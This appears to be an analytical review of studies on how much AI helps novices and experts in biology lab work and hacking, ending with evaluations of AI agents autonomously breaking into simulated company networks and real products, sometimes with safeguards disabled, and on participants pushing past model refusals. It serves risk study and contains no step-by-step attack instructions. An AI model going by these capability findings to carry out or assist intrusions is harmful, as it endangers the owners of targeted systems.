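Novices with AI did no better than those without it on the longest problem, a virology design challenge. The group with AI scored 53 percent and the group without it scored 58 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had given all participants the key published paper behind the task and up to two hours to study it before starting. They think this probably reduced the benefit of AI because participants had to interpret the relevant literature but didn't have to find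 it.

The collation argument predicts this result, because the novices already had the right source. Their technical background does not seem to explain why AI failed to help, since people from the same technical group scored 78 percent with AI and 17 percent without it on a computing task from another benchmark.

But the paper was not the only difference between this problem and the others. Only 15 people attempted it, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. The AI group did better on one of its six parts and worse on three. The researchers did not give the paper to the models, so participants may have had a better source than the chatbot they were consulting. When tested alone, two of the four models also refused most or all of the requests. If they also refused participants, AI would have looked unhelpful for a reason unrelated to collation.

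The researchers also left a required section out of the instructions. This matters less for comparing the two groups of novices, because both worked from the same instructions. It mainly complicates the comparison between people and models.

To isolate the paper's effect, the study would also have needed two groups without the paper, one with AI and one without. If, for example, AI had raised scores from 20 to 50 percent for people without the paper but only from 50 to 55 percent for people with it, the paper would have made most of AI's help unnecessary.

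Other evidence from the same study points away from collation. The researchers used AI to label what participants wrote about their work, and found that people with AI corrected major errors much more often but did not do significantly more independent research or explanation. They concluded that error correction may explain the improvement better than information gathering. However, the estimated increase in error correction was very imprecise, ranging from 6 to 67 percentage points. Independent research is also an odd measure of collation, because someone whose chatbot gathers the information has less research to do. Participants most often named explanations and information retrieval as the most useful help, while only 12 percent named error detection.

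### Breadth against physical work

Both studies tested a broad subject, biology, but some of their tasks were narrow. The handling task was a standard technique with good guides and videos, and the design problem became narrow once everyone had the key paper. The full set of core tasks was broader, drawing on several techniques and on choices that no guide covered. The virology questions were also broader, covering practical problems whose answers were hard to find in any one place. This sorting is a matter of judgement, since the researchers did not design their tasks to differ in breadth.

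| Where people worked | One good text covers most of the task | No single text covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Careful handling: 69% with AI, 55% without | All three core tasks: 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without |
| Computer | Design problem with its key paper: 53% with AI, 58% without | Virology troubleshooting: 28% with AI, 5% without |

At the computer, AI helped a lot with the scattered material and not at all with the problem that came with a paper, which fits the collation argument. In the laboratory, however, the narrow task showed the clearest gain, while the broader set of tasks showed none. One reason may be that participants had to find their own guide to the handling technique, so AI still had some collation to do. Also, so few people finished all three core tasks that a benefit there would have been hard to detect. Still, the laboratory trial does not support the idea that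 breadth increases uplift.

AI helped much more at the computer than in the laboratory, and the models' age cannot explain the difference. Participants in both studies could use OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and the laboratory group also got GPT-5 partway through. Differences in safeguards don't explain it either, because some safeguards were switched off for the laboratory trial.

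Time may explain part of the difference. Laboratory participants had up to 156 hours, long enough for someone without AI to gather a good deal of information. If AI mainly saves time, it will raise scores more under a short deadline than under a long one, which gives the control group a chance to catch up. But novices without AI improved little as they spent longer on the computer problems, so a few more hours would probably not have closed the gap. Half the laboratory participants also came from biological fields, and they may have known better what to search for than the computer study's English and film graduates.

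The two studies' outcomes are not directly comparable. The computer benchmarks gave credit for a correct answer even if the person could not have acted on it, whereas participants in the laboratory had to find the right answer and act on it at every step. Even if AI had helped equally with the thinking in both studies, its effect on the finished laboratory work would probably have been smaller.

Physical work also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* notes that laboratories produce failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. Tests built around figures chosen for scientific papers may miss these problems. A novice has to make sense of them before asking a chatbot what went wrong.

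Professionals have a similar problem. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory. These researchers are already trained in lab work, so a lack of basic manual skill is unlikely to be the reason. Part of the reason may be that a chatbot can explain an experiment, but someone still has to carry it out and wait for the result.

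AI models also struggle to choose what to do next, even when they have no physical work to do. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked them to choose the next step. The best agents met about 41 percent of the criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the necessary knowledge. The test had only 20 tasks and based its criteria on what the laboratories had actually decided, which may not always have been the only sensible choice. Still, it suggests that some of AI's weakness in laboratory work is poor judgement about evidence, which better models could overcome without any change in the physical work.

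Hacking requires no manual skill and much less waiting than lab work because it is done in software. The biology studies therefore support expecting high uplift in hacking more because it happens on a computer than because it is a broad subject. The main evidence that breadth matters is one benchmark with 15 participants, and its result has several other possible explanations.

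## How novices and skilled users fared with chatbots on practice attacks

RAND ran a trial for UK AISI to test how much AI helps novices with hacking. With the chatbots of 2025, novices did somewhat better on the easiest practice attack, but almost nobody finished the harder ones. These results look more like those from the biology laboratory, although the biology studies gave reason to expect that AI would help novices a lot with hacking, since all of it can be done at a computer.

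### RAND's trial

Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial from September 2025 to January 2026. They gave 157 people, some novices and some with technical skills, three attack chains to complete. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half the participants could use OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other half had no AI.

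Participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots, not as agents, according to *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity.

AI raised the completion rate for the easiest chain by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for technical participants. Among those who finished, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. The speed differences were not statistically significant, and neither were most of the differences in completion.

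An 18-point gain could be due to chance because the groups were small. If the two skill levels were equally common, each of the four groups had about 39 people. If AI raised novices' completion rate from 20 to 38 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gain would run from a 2-point loss to a 38-point gain. The comparison between skill levels is even less certain. If technical participants went from 50 to 55 percent, the interval for the 13-point difference between the two gains would run from about -17 to 43 points. The trial is therefore compatible with AI helping novices much more than technical people, helping both equally, or helping technical people more.

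The speed ratios have a further problem, because they cover only people who finished. If AI helped some slow participants finish who would otherwise have failed, their times would count in the AI group's average, while similar people in the control group would be left out. The ratios would then understate how much AI sped people up.

Almost everyone failed the harder chains with or without AI, so those results can't show who gained more. They do show that a 2025 chatbot wasn't enough to turn these participants into competent attackers in a day. That limit was specific to the chatbots of the time, since RAND later found that an agent running 2026 models could solve all the challenges.

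Refusals may also have reduced the uplift. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once, and 40 percent of them needed three or more follow-ups. Comparing people who were refused with people who weren't would not show how much refusals reduced the uplift, because the first group may have asked for more help or reached more dangerous parts of the task.

### Help at the start of an attack

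Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would be a similar boost on every task. They think AI gave novices some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on.

One would expect some fading even if AI helped equally with every step. In the step model described earlier, suppose AI raises a novice's chance at each step from 0.5 to 0.7. The share of novices who complete one step then rises by 20 percentage points. The rise is 24 points for two steps, 18 for four and only 5 for eight, because few people in either group get that far. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only the people who reached each question, but then the comparison is no longer fair. If AI gets weaker participants through the first question, the AI group will have more weak participants at the second.

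The later questions may also have been harder for the chatbots. In that case, novices would have stopped benefiting because the advice got worse, even if they still needed help.

If the gains really are concentrated early, that fits part of the collation argument, since a chatbot can supply the basic vocabulary and the order of steps in its first few answers. But a broad subject should keep creating the need for such help. A person who has learned enough about networks to get through the first questions is a beginner again when the attack moves on to operating systems, so the argument predicts a new gain each time the attack enters a new field. If the gain came only at the beginning, the chatbot would be working more like a good introductory course, which a novice could find without AI.

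The trial also can't separate knowledge from motivation, because the chatbot could provide both. A novice who gets a useful answer to the first question has learned something and found that the task isn't hopeless. Taking the chatbot away after that question wouldn't help, since the knowledge and the confidence could both last. The trial suggested earlier, in which one group gets a beginner's guide instead of a chatbot, could separate them if another group got encouragement or hourly pay but no technical help. If the guide helped as much as the chatbot, and the encouragement or pay didn't help, knowledge would be the likely explanation.

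How far the trial's result applies to real attackers depends partly on whether the chatbot helped mainly by keeping volunteers from giving up. Volunteers lose little by quitting. A criminal who expects to make money may persist anyway and would gain less from that kind of help, while a bored teenager might gain more. RAND seems to take the possibility seriously, since it advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers as well as to patch known vulnerabilities.

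### Understanding an unfamiliar program

The clearest evidence for skill-levelling comes from a narrower task, reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without the source code its programmers wrote. Attackers use it to look for flaws, and defenders use it to study malicious software. In 2024 and 2025, for *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues gave 24 novices and 24 experts two programs each to reverse engineer. Each participant could use AI on only one of the two, chosen at random. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Pro, all older than those in RAND's trial.

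Participants could read each program but not run it. They explained in writing how someone could obtain a hidden flag, and two researchers scored each explanation out of 8. The study measured the rate of understanding as the score divided by the time taken. Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, an improvement of about 98 percent when calculated from the unrounded averages. Experts' rates hardly changed. The difference between novices with AI and experts was not statistically significant, so the study describes the novices as reaching expert levels.

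That description can mislead because stopping early can raise a person's rate. Someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes has a higher rate than someone who earns 6 points in 75, but the second person understands the program much better. Averaged over both programs, experts scored 4.8 and novices 3.1. The study also had only 24 people at each level, so the lack of a significant difference in rates doesn't show that the rates were equal. And these novices had an average of two years' experience in reverse engineering, so the study provides little evidence about complete beginners.

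Still, the models helped with standard code. The programs contained 13 functions, or blocks of code, that carried out standard, publicly documented algorithms. The models named 85 percent of them accurately, compared with 66 percent for people. On 37 other functions, the models were right 57 percent of the time and people 65 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. This is roughly what collation would produce, since a model trained on the public literature can recognise algorithms that others have described but is less useful on code written for one program. One novice said that the AI identified standard parts almost instantly, leaving more time for the interesting ones.

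The models did worst at finding vulnerabilities, the part most relevant to an attack. In about 20 percent of sessions, participants pursued a false idea from the AI, such as a flaw that didn't exist, according to a summary by EURECOM, a French research institute involved in the study. They sometimes spent twice as long as they otherwise would have. The vulnerability feature was also the only one whose heavier users tended to understand the program less. Experts often followed the false leads too, even though they distrusted the feature, so knowing a subject well doesn't always protect people from plausible mistakes, especially ones that take an hour to check.

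With AI, novices also recovered an average of 67 names, comments and other labels in the programs, up from 41, and experts recovered 84, up from 54. People who added more labels by hand tended to understand more, but the number of labels the AI created was unrelated to understanding. Perhaps people come to understand code by working out good names for its parts, and don't gain that understanding when AI supplies the names. Or people who already understood the code may have found more to label.

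EURECOM compares the experts' experience with a METR trial in which experienced programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools from early 2025. In both cases, people already good at a task spent time checking and correcting the AI. These results are from models one or two generations behind those of late 2026, and a model that invents fewer flaws would waste less of an expert's time.

### Beginners in hacking competitions

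*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one undergraduate for almost a year, starting in late 2024. She had never taken part in a hacking competition, but had worked for about six years operating and engineering computer systems. She used an agent that combined OpenAI and Anthropic models with existing security tools. The researchers compared her results with the reports of 29 people who had tried challenges from Austria's national competition.

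The student found that AI gave her an overview, a structure and guidance, which made the early stages less demanding. She tried many strategies and spent little time on each. This sounds like RAND's onboarding uplift, and it gives some idea of how onboarding feels to a novice. It doesn't show how much AI helped, because nobody observed her attempting the work without it. She also co-wrote the study, so she had a much better reason to keep going than most beginners.

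*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger group, 41 of the 95 people in a 24-hour university CTF with 17 new challenges. Participants could ask an AI assistant that offered a range of commercial and open models. The researchers read 2,299 of the chat messages and surveyed the players before and after the event.

Many teams planned to work alongside the assistant but began to hand it whole tasks as time pressure grew. People with more expertise gave it more technical detail and got better results. People with less expertise often wrote vague requests and repeated them, hoping for a better answer, which the researchers call "answer shopping". An agent that wrote its own prompts outscored most human teams, so the models could evidently do more than many players got them to do.

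But some people with little or no knowledge of the subject did well. They asked the assistant to explain the concepts they were missing, then solved challenges they could not otherwise have approached. Those who kept asking for answers in the hope that one would work also started with little knowledge, so the difference seems to have been how they used the assistant. This makes it hard to generalize about how chatbots affect novices.

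Experience with AI seemed to make up for some lack of hacking knowledge. Players with little hacking expertise but a lot of AI expertise achieved competitive scores, while some with moderate hacking expertise and little AI expertise solved few challenges. However, the researchers measured AI expertise by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI. People with the top rating had solved more than ten, so they were not really beginners at security. Only three of the 41 participants rated as hacking experts, so the study provides little evidence about the most skilled users.

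Among the highest scorers, knowing something about security mattered more than competition experience. Eight of the top ten had attended at most two previous competitions, and four of those eight were competing for the first time. Seven of the eight had at least intermediate knowledge of security.

Everyone in the study had access to AI, so these patterns show who did well with it but can't show who gained from it. Knowledgeable players would probably have outscored the others in a competition without AI too.

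### Hack The Box's comparison of teams

The largest comparison comes from a competition that Hack The Box held in November 2025. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* covers 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 teams that worked without AI. The teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges. Seventy-three percent of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46 percent of the human-only teams.

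AI's advantage in solving challenges was largest when lower-ranked teams were included, while its advantage in speed was largest among the top teams. Press coverage made this look like a simple victory for expertise. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that weaker teams with AI were 12.5 percent slower than comparable teams without it, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Being slower does not mean that these teams solved fewer challenges.

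| Teams compared | Solve rate of AI teams relative to human-only teams | Speed of AI teams relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10 percent | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5 percent | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

The two patterns may have the same cause. If AI helps a weak team solve a challenge it would otherwise have failed, the team adds a success to the solve rate and a slow time to the speed figures. The overall speed figure is doubtful in any case, because Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 1.4 times as fast, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were marginally slower on average.

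A strong team also has less room to improve. A team that solves half the challenges without AI can at most double that number with it. The best human-only team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32.

The pattern across difficulty levels also changes when the gains are measured in percentage points instead of ratios. On challenges rated "very easy", AI teams had a solve rate of 42.6 percent and human-only teams 19.1 percent. On "easy" ones, the rates were 20.1 and 5.9 percent. The ratio was larger on the easy challenges, but the gain was smaller, at 14 points instead of 24. Hack The Box says that AI's advantage peaked on medium challenges, at 3.89 times, but that figure is a ratio, and the gain in points may have peaked at a different difficulty.

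None of this compares novices with experts directly. Hack The Box ranked teams by their competition results, which depended partly on their AI, so a beginner with an excellent agent could rank far above an experienced team with a badly configured one. If the company took the top 5 percent of each group, there were only six elite AI teams.

Teams also chose whether to enter with AI. People who can set up an agent for a competition probably know more about computers than the average entrant, which could explain some of the higher solve rate. Hack The Box has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it sells cybersecurity training and the report advises companies to buy training in both security and AI. A later Hack The Box report says that AI "amplified prepared teams". The median time to a solution fell from 26 hours in 2024 to 14 in 2026, though the company cautions that the number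 and mix of challenges changed over the period.

### Professionals with a newer agent

The finding that experts gain little from AI has not held up well on a different task with newer tools. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people with experience in penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). They paired people with similar experience and randomly gave one member of each pair an agent, Claude Code running the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model. Everyone then had eight hours to attack the same practice network.

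Testers with the agent averaged 66 points for the weaknesses they demonstrated, compared with 27 for those without it, and they outscored their partners in 18 of the 20 pairs. Thirteen of them got from the outer part of the network into the internal part, compared with three of the testers without AI. The highest score, 158, still went to a tester working without AI.

On its own, the agent scored 76, higher than the average for testers who used it, but it never reached the internal network. It kept finding weaknesses in the outer part, whereas people told it when to abandon one target and try another. One tester kept going after the agent reported that it had run out of options, and the agent later broke through. Another accepted a similar report and stopped. Neither decision required much technical work, although experience may have helped the first tester judge that the agent was wrong.

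The professionals didn't catch all of the agent's mistakes either. Expert reviewers rejected about a quarter of the weaknesses the AI group reported, compared with roughly a fifth of those the others reported. But the AI group reported nearly three times as many, so it still had far more valid ones.

Yu and colleagues did not test novices, so their study can't show whether novices or professionals gain more, but it does show that professionals can gain a great deal. Their results could differ from the reverse-engineering study's because of the newer model, the use of an agent instead of an assistant, or the task. Working on a whole network also takes knowledge of more fields than working on a single program, which would fit the earlier point that experts are novices in most of a broad subject.

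### Does AI level skills or reward expertise?

Part of the disagreement is over who counts as a novice. Basque and colleagues' novices had two years of relevant experience, and Schachner and Wachter's had six years in computing. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a trial of Llama 3 405B that year in which Meta used an even looser definition. Meta counted 31 of 62 employees as novices because they had no experience of attacking systems, but everyone had to be familiar with the Linux command line. People who can already use a command line have passed one of the first obstacles for a complete beginner. If AI helps most at the very start, such studies will miss some of its effect.

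| Study | AI used | Evidence that novices gain more | Evidence that skill still pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's trial | Chatbots available in 2025 | Larger gain on the easiest chain, but too uncertain to rely on | None either way on the harder chains |
| Reverse engineering | GPT-4o and models of its time | Novices understood programs faster, experts hardly did | Experts had higher scores overall |
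| University competition | A range of models, in a study published in 2026 | Some beginners learned enough to solve challenges | Knowledgeable players wrote better requests and scored higher |
| Hack The Box | Teams' own agents in November 2025 | Largest ratio of solve rates when weaker teams were included | Largest speed advantage among top teams |
| Professional testers | Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 2026 | No novices took part | Average score more than doubled |

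The difficulty of the task can also determine whether novices or experts appear to gain more. As a made-up example, suppose AI triples everyone's odds of success, where odds are the number of successes for each failure. Novices and experts then get the same proportional help, but their gains in percentage points look very different.

| Person and task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in percentage points |
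|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, easy task | 25% | 50% | 25 |
| Expert, easy task | 90% | 96% | 6 |
| Novice, hard task | 1% | 3% | 2 |
| Expert, hard task | 25% | 50% | 25 |

A researcher who used only the easy task would report skill-levelling, and one who used only the hard task would report that AI rewards expertise. RAND's gains of 18 and 5 points on its easiest chain resemble the first two rows. Even if a larger trial confirmed those gains, they wouldn't prove that the chatbots gave novices better help, because technical participants may just have needed it less.

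How novices compare with experts also depends on the measure. Ratios tend to favour novices, as in the step model. Speed among people who succeed tends to favour experts, because a novice who barely succeeds is usually slow. Final scores also favour experts, since they include everything a person knew beforehand. The gain in percentage points, combined with the number of people who try, is the most useful measure for estimating how many more attacks will succeed.

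On that measure, skill-levelling and expert advantage can both occur and cause different kinds of harm. With the invented rates above, AI would produce 2,500 more successes among 10,000 novices attempting the easy task, and 25 more among 100 experts attempting the hard one. The novices' extra successes would mostly be against poorly protected systems, while the experts' would be against systems that had been much safer, where a single success could do more damage than hundreds of the novices' successes.

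## What AI agents can do without a skilled user

Most people in the trials described so far used AI as a chatbot, so they had to understand its advice well enough to act on it, whereas an agent carries out the steps itself. In 2026, agents finished practice attacks that nearly everyone in RAND's human trial had failed to complete, and newer agents broke into simulated company networks with no human help. It is less certain how much of this a novice could get an agent to do just by asking, because the tests mostly measured agents that researchers had set up.

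### Acting, checking and trying again

When a chatbot suggests a command, the novice has to run it in the right place, read the result and decide what to report back. They may mistake a harmless warning for a failure, or leave out the line of an error message that explains the problem. An agent runs the command itself and receives the whole result. If the command didn't work, the agent can look for the reason and try something else, and it can keep doing this for hours without the user's help.

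To work this way, a model needs additional software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools and helps it divide a long task into parts. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that better instructions and tools raised one model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points, with no change to the model itself. Anyone who downloads a well-made agent gets improvements like these without needing to know about them.

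Retrying failed steps makes an agent much more likely to complete a long attack. If it has a 90 percent chance of success at each of 32 steps, allowing one retry per step raises its chance of completing them all from about 3 percent to 72 percent, and allowing two raises it to 97 percent. These figures assume that each retry is as likely to work as the first try, which is too optimistic if the agent has misunderstood the system. A person with a chatbot can retry too, but each try takes time and patience.

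Collation puts scattered knowledge into a form that a novice can use, but the novice still has to apply it. An agent can apply the knowledge itself, so the novice never needs to learn it. An agent can also learn things that no published source contains, such as how a particular machine responds to a request, by making the request. A novice who would otherwise have to study networks, operating systems and databases may only have to wait longer for the agent to finish.

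When an agent does the work, novices still gain more in a broad subject than in a narrow one, but only because they do so badly in the broad one without the agent. Suppose an agent completes 90 percent of tasks on a computer, whether they are narrow or broad. If novices complete 60 percent of the narrow tasks with a good tutorial and 2 percent of the broad ones with a search engine, the agent adds 30 percentage points in the first case and 88 in the second. The agent's own success depends on whether it can do the work, and it could fail at a narrow task that requires physical work.

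### Skill and ability

The security expert Bruce Schneier describes this as a growing gap between skill and ability. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, a July 2026 post on his blog, Schneier on Security, he argues that the two words meant the same thing for most of history, until computers separated them. In 1998, seven members of a hacker group called L0pht told a US Senate committee that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The claim was partly bravado, but what they could do depended on their own skill. Script kiddies, who used tools written by others, had ability without skill. AI agents widen the gap because they can carry out an attack with little direction.

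Schneier also worries about who gets the ability. Doctors know how to poison people and engineers know how to blow up bridges, but very few of them do. He thinks this is because the long training in these skills also teaches a moral code. One reader of his blog suggested another reason, that people who want a quick way to do harm seldom have the patience for a professional education. Another pointed out that teachers tend to fail students they consider dangerous.

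All three explanations imply that an agent would give dangerous abilities to people who previously would not have acquired them. But they fit medicine better than hacking. Many hackers teach themselves, so no teacher can fail them and they don't have to join a profession. Training therefore probably never kept as many dangerous people out of hacking as it did out of medicine.

Schneier thinks that today's AI systems all work better when skilled attackers use them. His distinction therefore leaves open how much ability an unskilled person can get from an agent.

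### RAND's re-test

RAND's re-test comes closest to answering that question, because it used the same practice attacks as RAND's human trial. Sperisen and colleagues gave them to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Participants in the human trial had eight hours and almost never finished the harder challenges, even with technical skills and a chatbot.

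The researchers used straightforward prompts that contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and did little else except intervene when a process stopped responding. They also used publicly available models, whereas many tests of the most capable models use versions with their safeguards switched off.

RAND concludes that people without any cyber expertise can now solve these challenges, provided they can install Claude Code. This is an inference, because the researchers ran the agent themselves and no such people took part. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution and what success would look like, and they could tell a hung process from a slow one. A novice might have given up, or kept waiting for a program that had stopped.

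The re-test also had no control group, so it could not measure uplift directly. The earlier trial provides a rough baseline, since novices without AI almost never finished the harder challenges. If novices could run the agent as well as the researchers did, the uplift on those challenges would be close to 100 percentage points. Even if only half of them could, it would be about 50 points, far more than the 18-point gain that chatbots gave novices on the easiest challenge.

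This change could be due to the switch from chatbots to agents, the newer models, or both. A novice using a 2026 model as a chatbot might have done much better than one using a 2025 model. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to give some novices a new model as a chatbot and others the same model as an agent.

Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had already made against the same target. They warn that the same could happen outside a test if a company only partly cleans up after a break-in, since the next attacker's agent could build on what the first one left behind.

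RAND thinks it reasonable to assume that novices will be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. Script kiddies used to need a skilled programmer to prepare the code, even for a known flaw, but an agent can now write and run it on demand. The re-test had no active defenders, so it supports RAND's assumption only for systems that nobody is actively defending. Sperisen and colleagues note that AI may be helping defenders as well.

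### AISI's four levels of difficulty

AISI has tested models for longer than RAND, so its results show how quickly the agents improved. It sorts its shorter cyber tasks into four levels by the skill and experience a person would need. The easiest level, technical non-expert, is for people who know about computers but have not specialised in security. Apprentice tasks require less than a year of experience, and expert tasks, the hardest, typically require more than 10 years. Practitioner tasks cover the wide range between apprentice and expert.

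The best models completed less than 9 percent of apprentice tasks in late 2023 and 50 percent in 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert tasks.

These percentages don't show a single trend, because they cover different skill levels and AISI set different limits on how much text the models could process. The limit was 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) on expert tasks and 2.5 million on apprentice tasks. The higher limit could explain part of the later success, since models often do better when they can keep trying.

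AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* avoids this problem by holding the limit at 2.5 million tokens. It compares models by the longest tasks they can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

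The rate is uncertain because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. The test set also had only six tasks of eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the lower token limit, so the tests were too easy to show the limits of its ability.

An "expert" task is one that a person would need years of experience to learn to do. A model that completes one does not necessarily know everything else such a person would. Someone with 10 years in security can usually also do easier tasks, explain what they did, and recognise when they are attacking the wrong machine. A model may not do all of these reliably, and a novice could not make up for its failures.

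### Whole attacks on simulated networks

The ranges test whether a model can combine separate abilities. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 concluded that AI systems could help at many steps but could not reliably carry out a long sequence without people. Agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. That conclusion was out of date within the year, at least for networks that nobody was defending.

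| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a corporate network | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
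| Zero Energy, a hardened corporate network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. The first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Opus 4.6 is one of the models that solved all of RAND's challenges, so an agent that solves every challenge in one set of tests may get only halfway through another.

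The increase from 3 successes in 10 attempts to 6 could easily be chance, because there were so few attempts. If it was real, it may not have required a large gain in ability. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that completes the range 30 percent of the time has about a 96.3 percent chance of success at each step, and one that completes it 60 percent of the time has about a 98.4 percent chance. When reliability at each step is already this high, small gains in it produce large gains in completed attacks.

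An attacker may not need a reliable agent. If each attempt had an independent 30 percent chance of working, five attempts would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success, although on a real network each failure might alert someone. The number of people trying also matters, because the same agent can fail against a target and then succeed on another try. A reader commenting on Schneier's essay argued that a huge increase in script kiddies would not matter because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. That argument is roughly right for people who all run the same program, but weaker for people who use agents.

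The first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish the Cooling Tower range. It got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers, so the failure was not good evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The later version was the first model to finish the range.

AISI had put a weak route into both of these ranges for models to find, but not into Zero Energy. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that AISI wanted to know whether models could find their own way through a company network whose design security experts had reviewed. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. It expected Zero Energy to stay difficult for much longer than it did, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

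GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some coverage compared those five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range. Building a network is a different task from attacking one, and nobody timed human attackers on Zero Energy.

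How the models succeeded also matters for the collation argument. AISI observed them forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, none of which it had seen in its earlier ranges. Someone who had read everything published about the software would still have had to do this work, so a novice with only a better guide to public knowledge would probably have failed.

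### What Zero Energy leaves out

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the models had their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. A setup mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but they began much like an attacker who already had a foothold in the network. The test is therefore better evidence that they could move through a network than that they could break into one from outside.

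The range also had no security team to notice an intruder and respond, though its machines had automated protection. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted over 15 hours, which would have given a real team a long time to catch it. Zorz (2026) adds in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had to turn off some Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation, and that the systems lacked the most recent patches.

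The network's small size could have affected the result in either direction. The network had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. A real company's network would give an attacker more to search through, but also more mistakes to exploit and employees to deceive.

Other limits could make the test understate what the models can do. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might improve the results, and GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but that result is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 percent.

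AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The models received only an objective, but specialists had written it, and it specified exactly what to obtain and from which part of the network. A novice who wants "the company's research" may not know where a company keeps it or what would count as having gained access. The agent might work this out for them, but Zero Energy did not test whether it could.

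### Irregular's tests on real products

Irregular, a company that tests the security capabilities of AI models, used real software and devices instead of a simulated company, and planted no flaws in them. Some challenges in the test, called FrontierCyber, required the model to find a new vulnerability, while others could be solved with a known one. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

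| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |

GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including some in widely used software and mobile devices, and Irregular is reporting them to the organisations responsible. But it solved no challenge in the top tier. Irregular concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The model solved Zero Energy in every completed run, so "hardened" evidently covers a wide range of defences.

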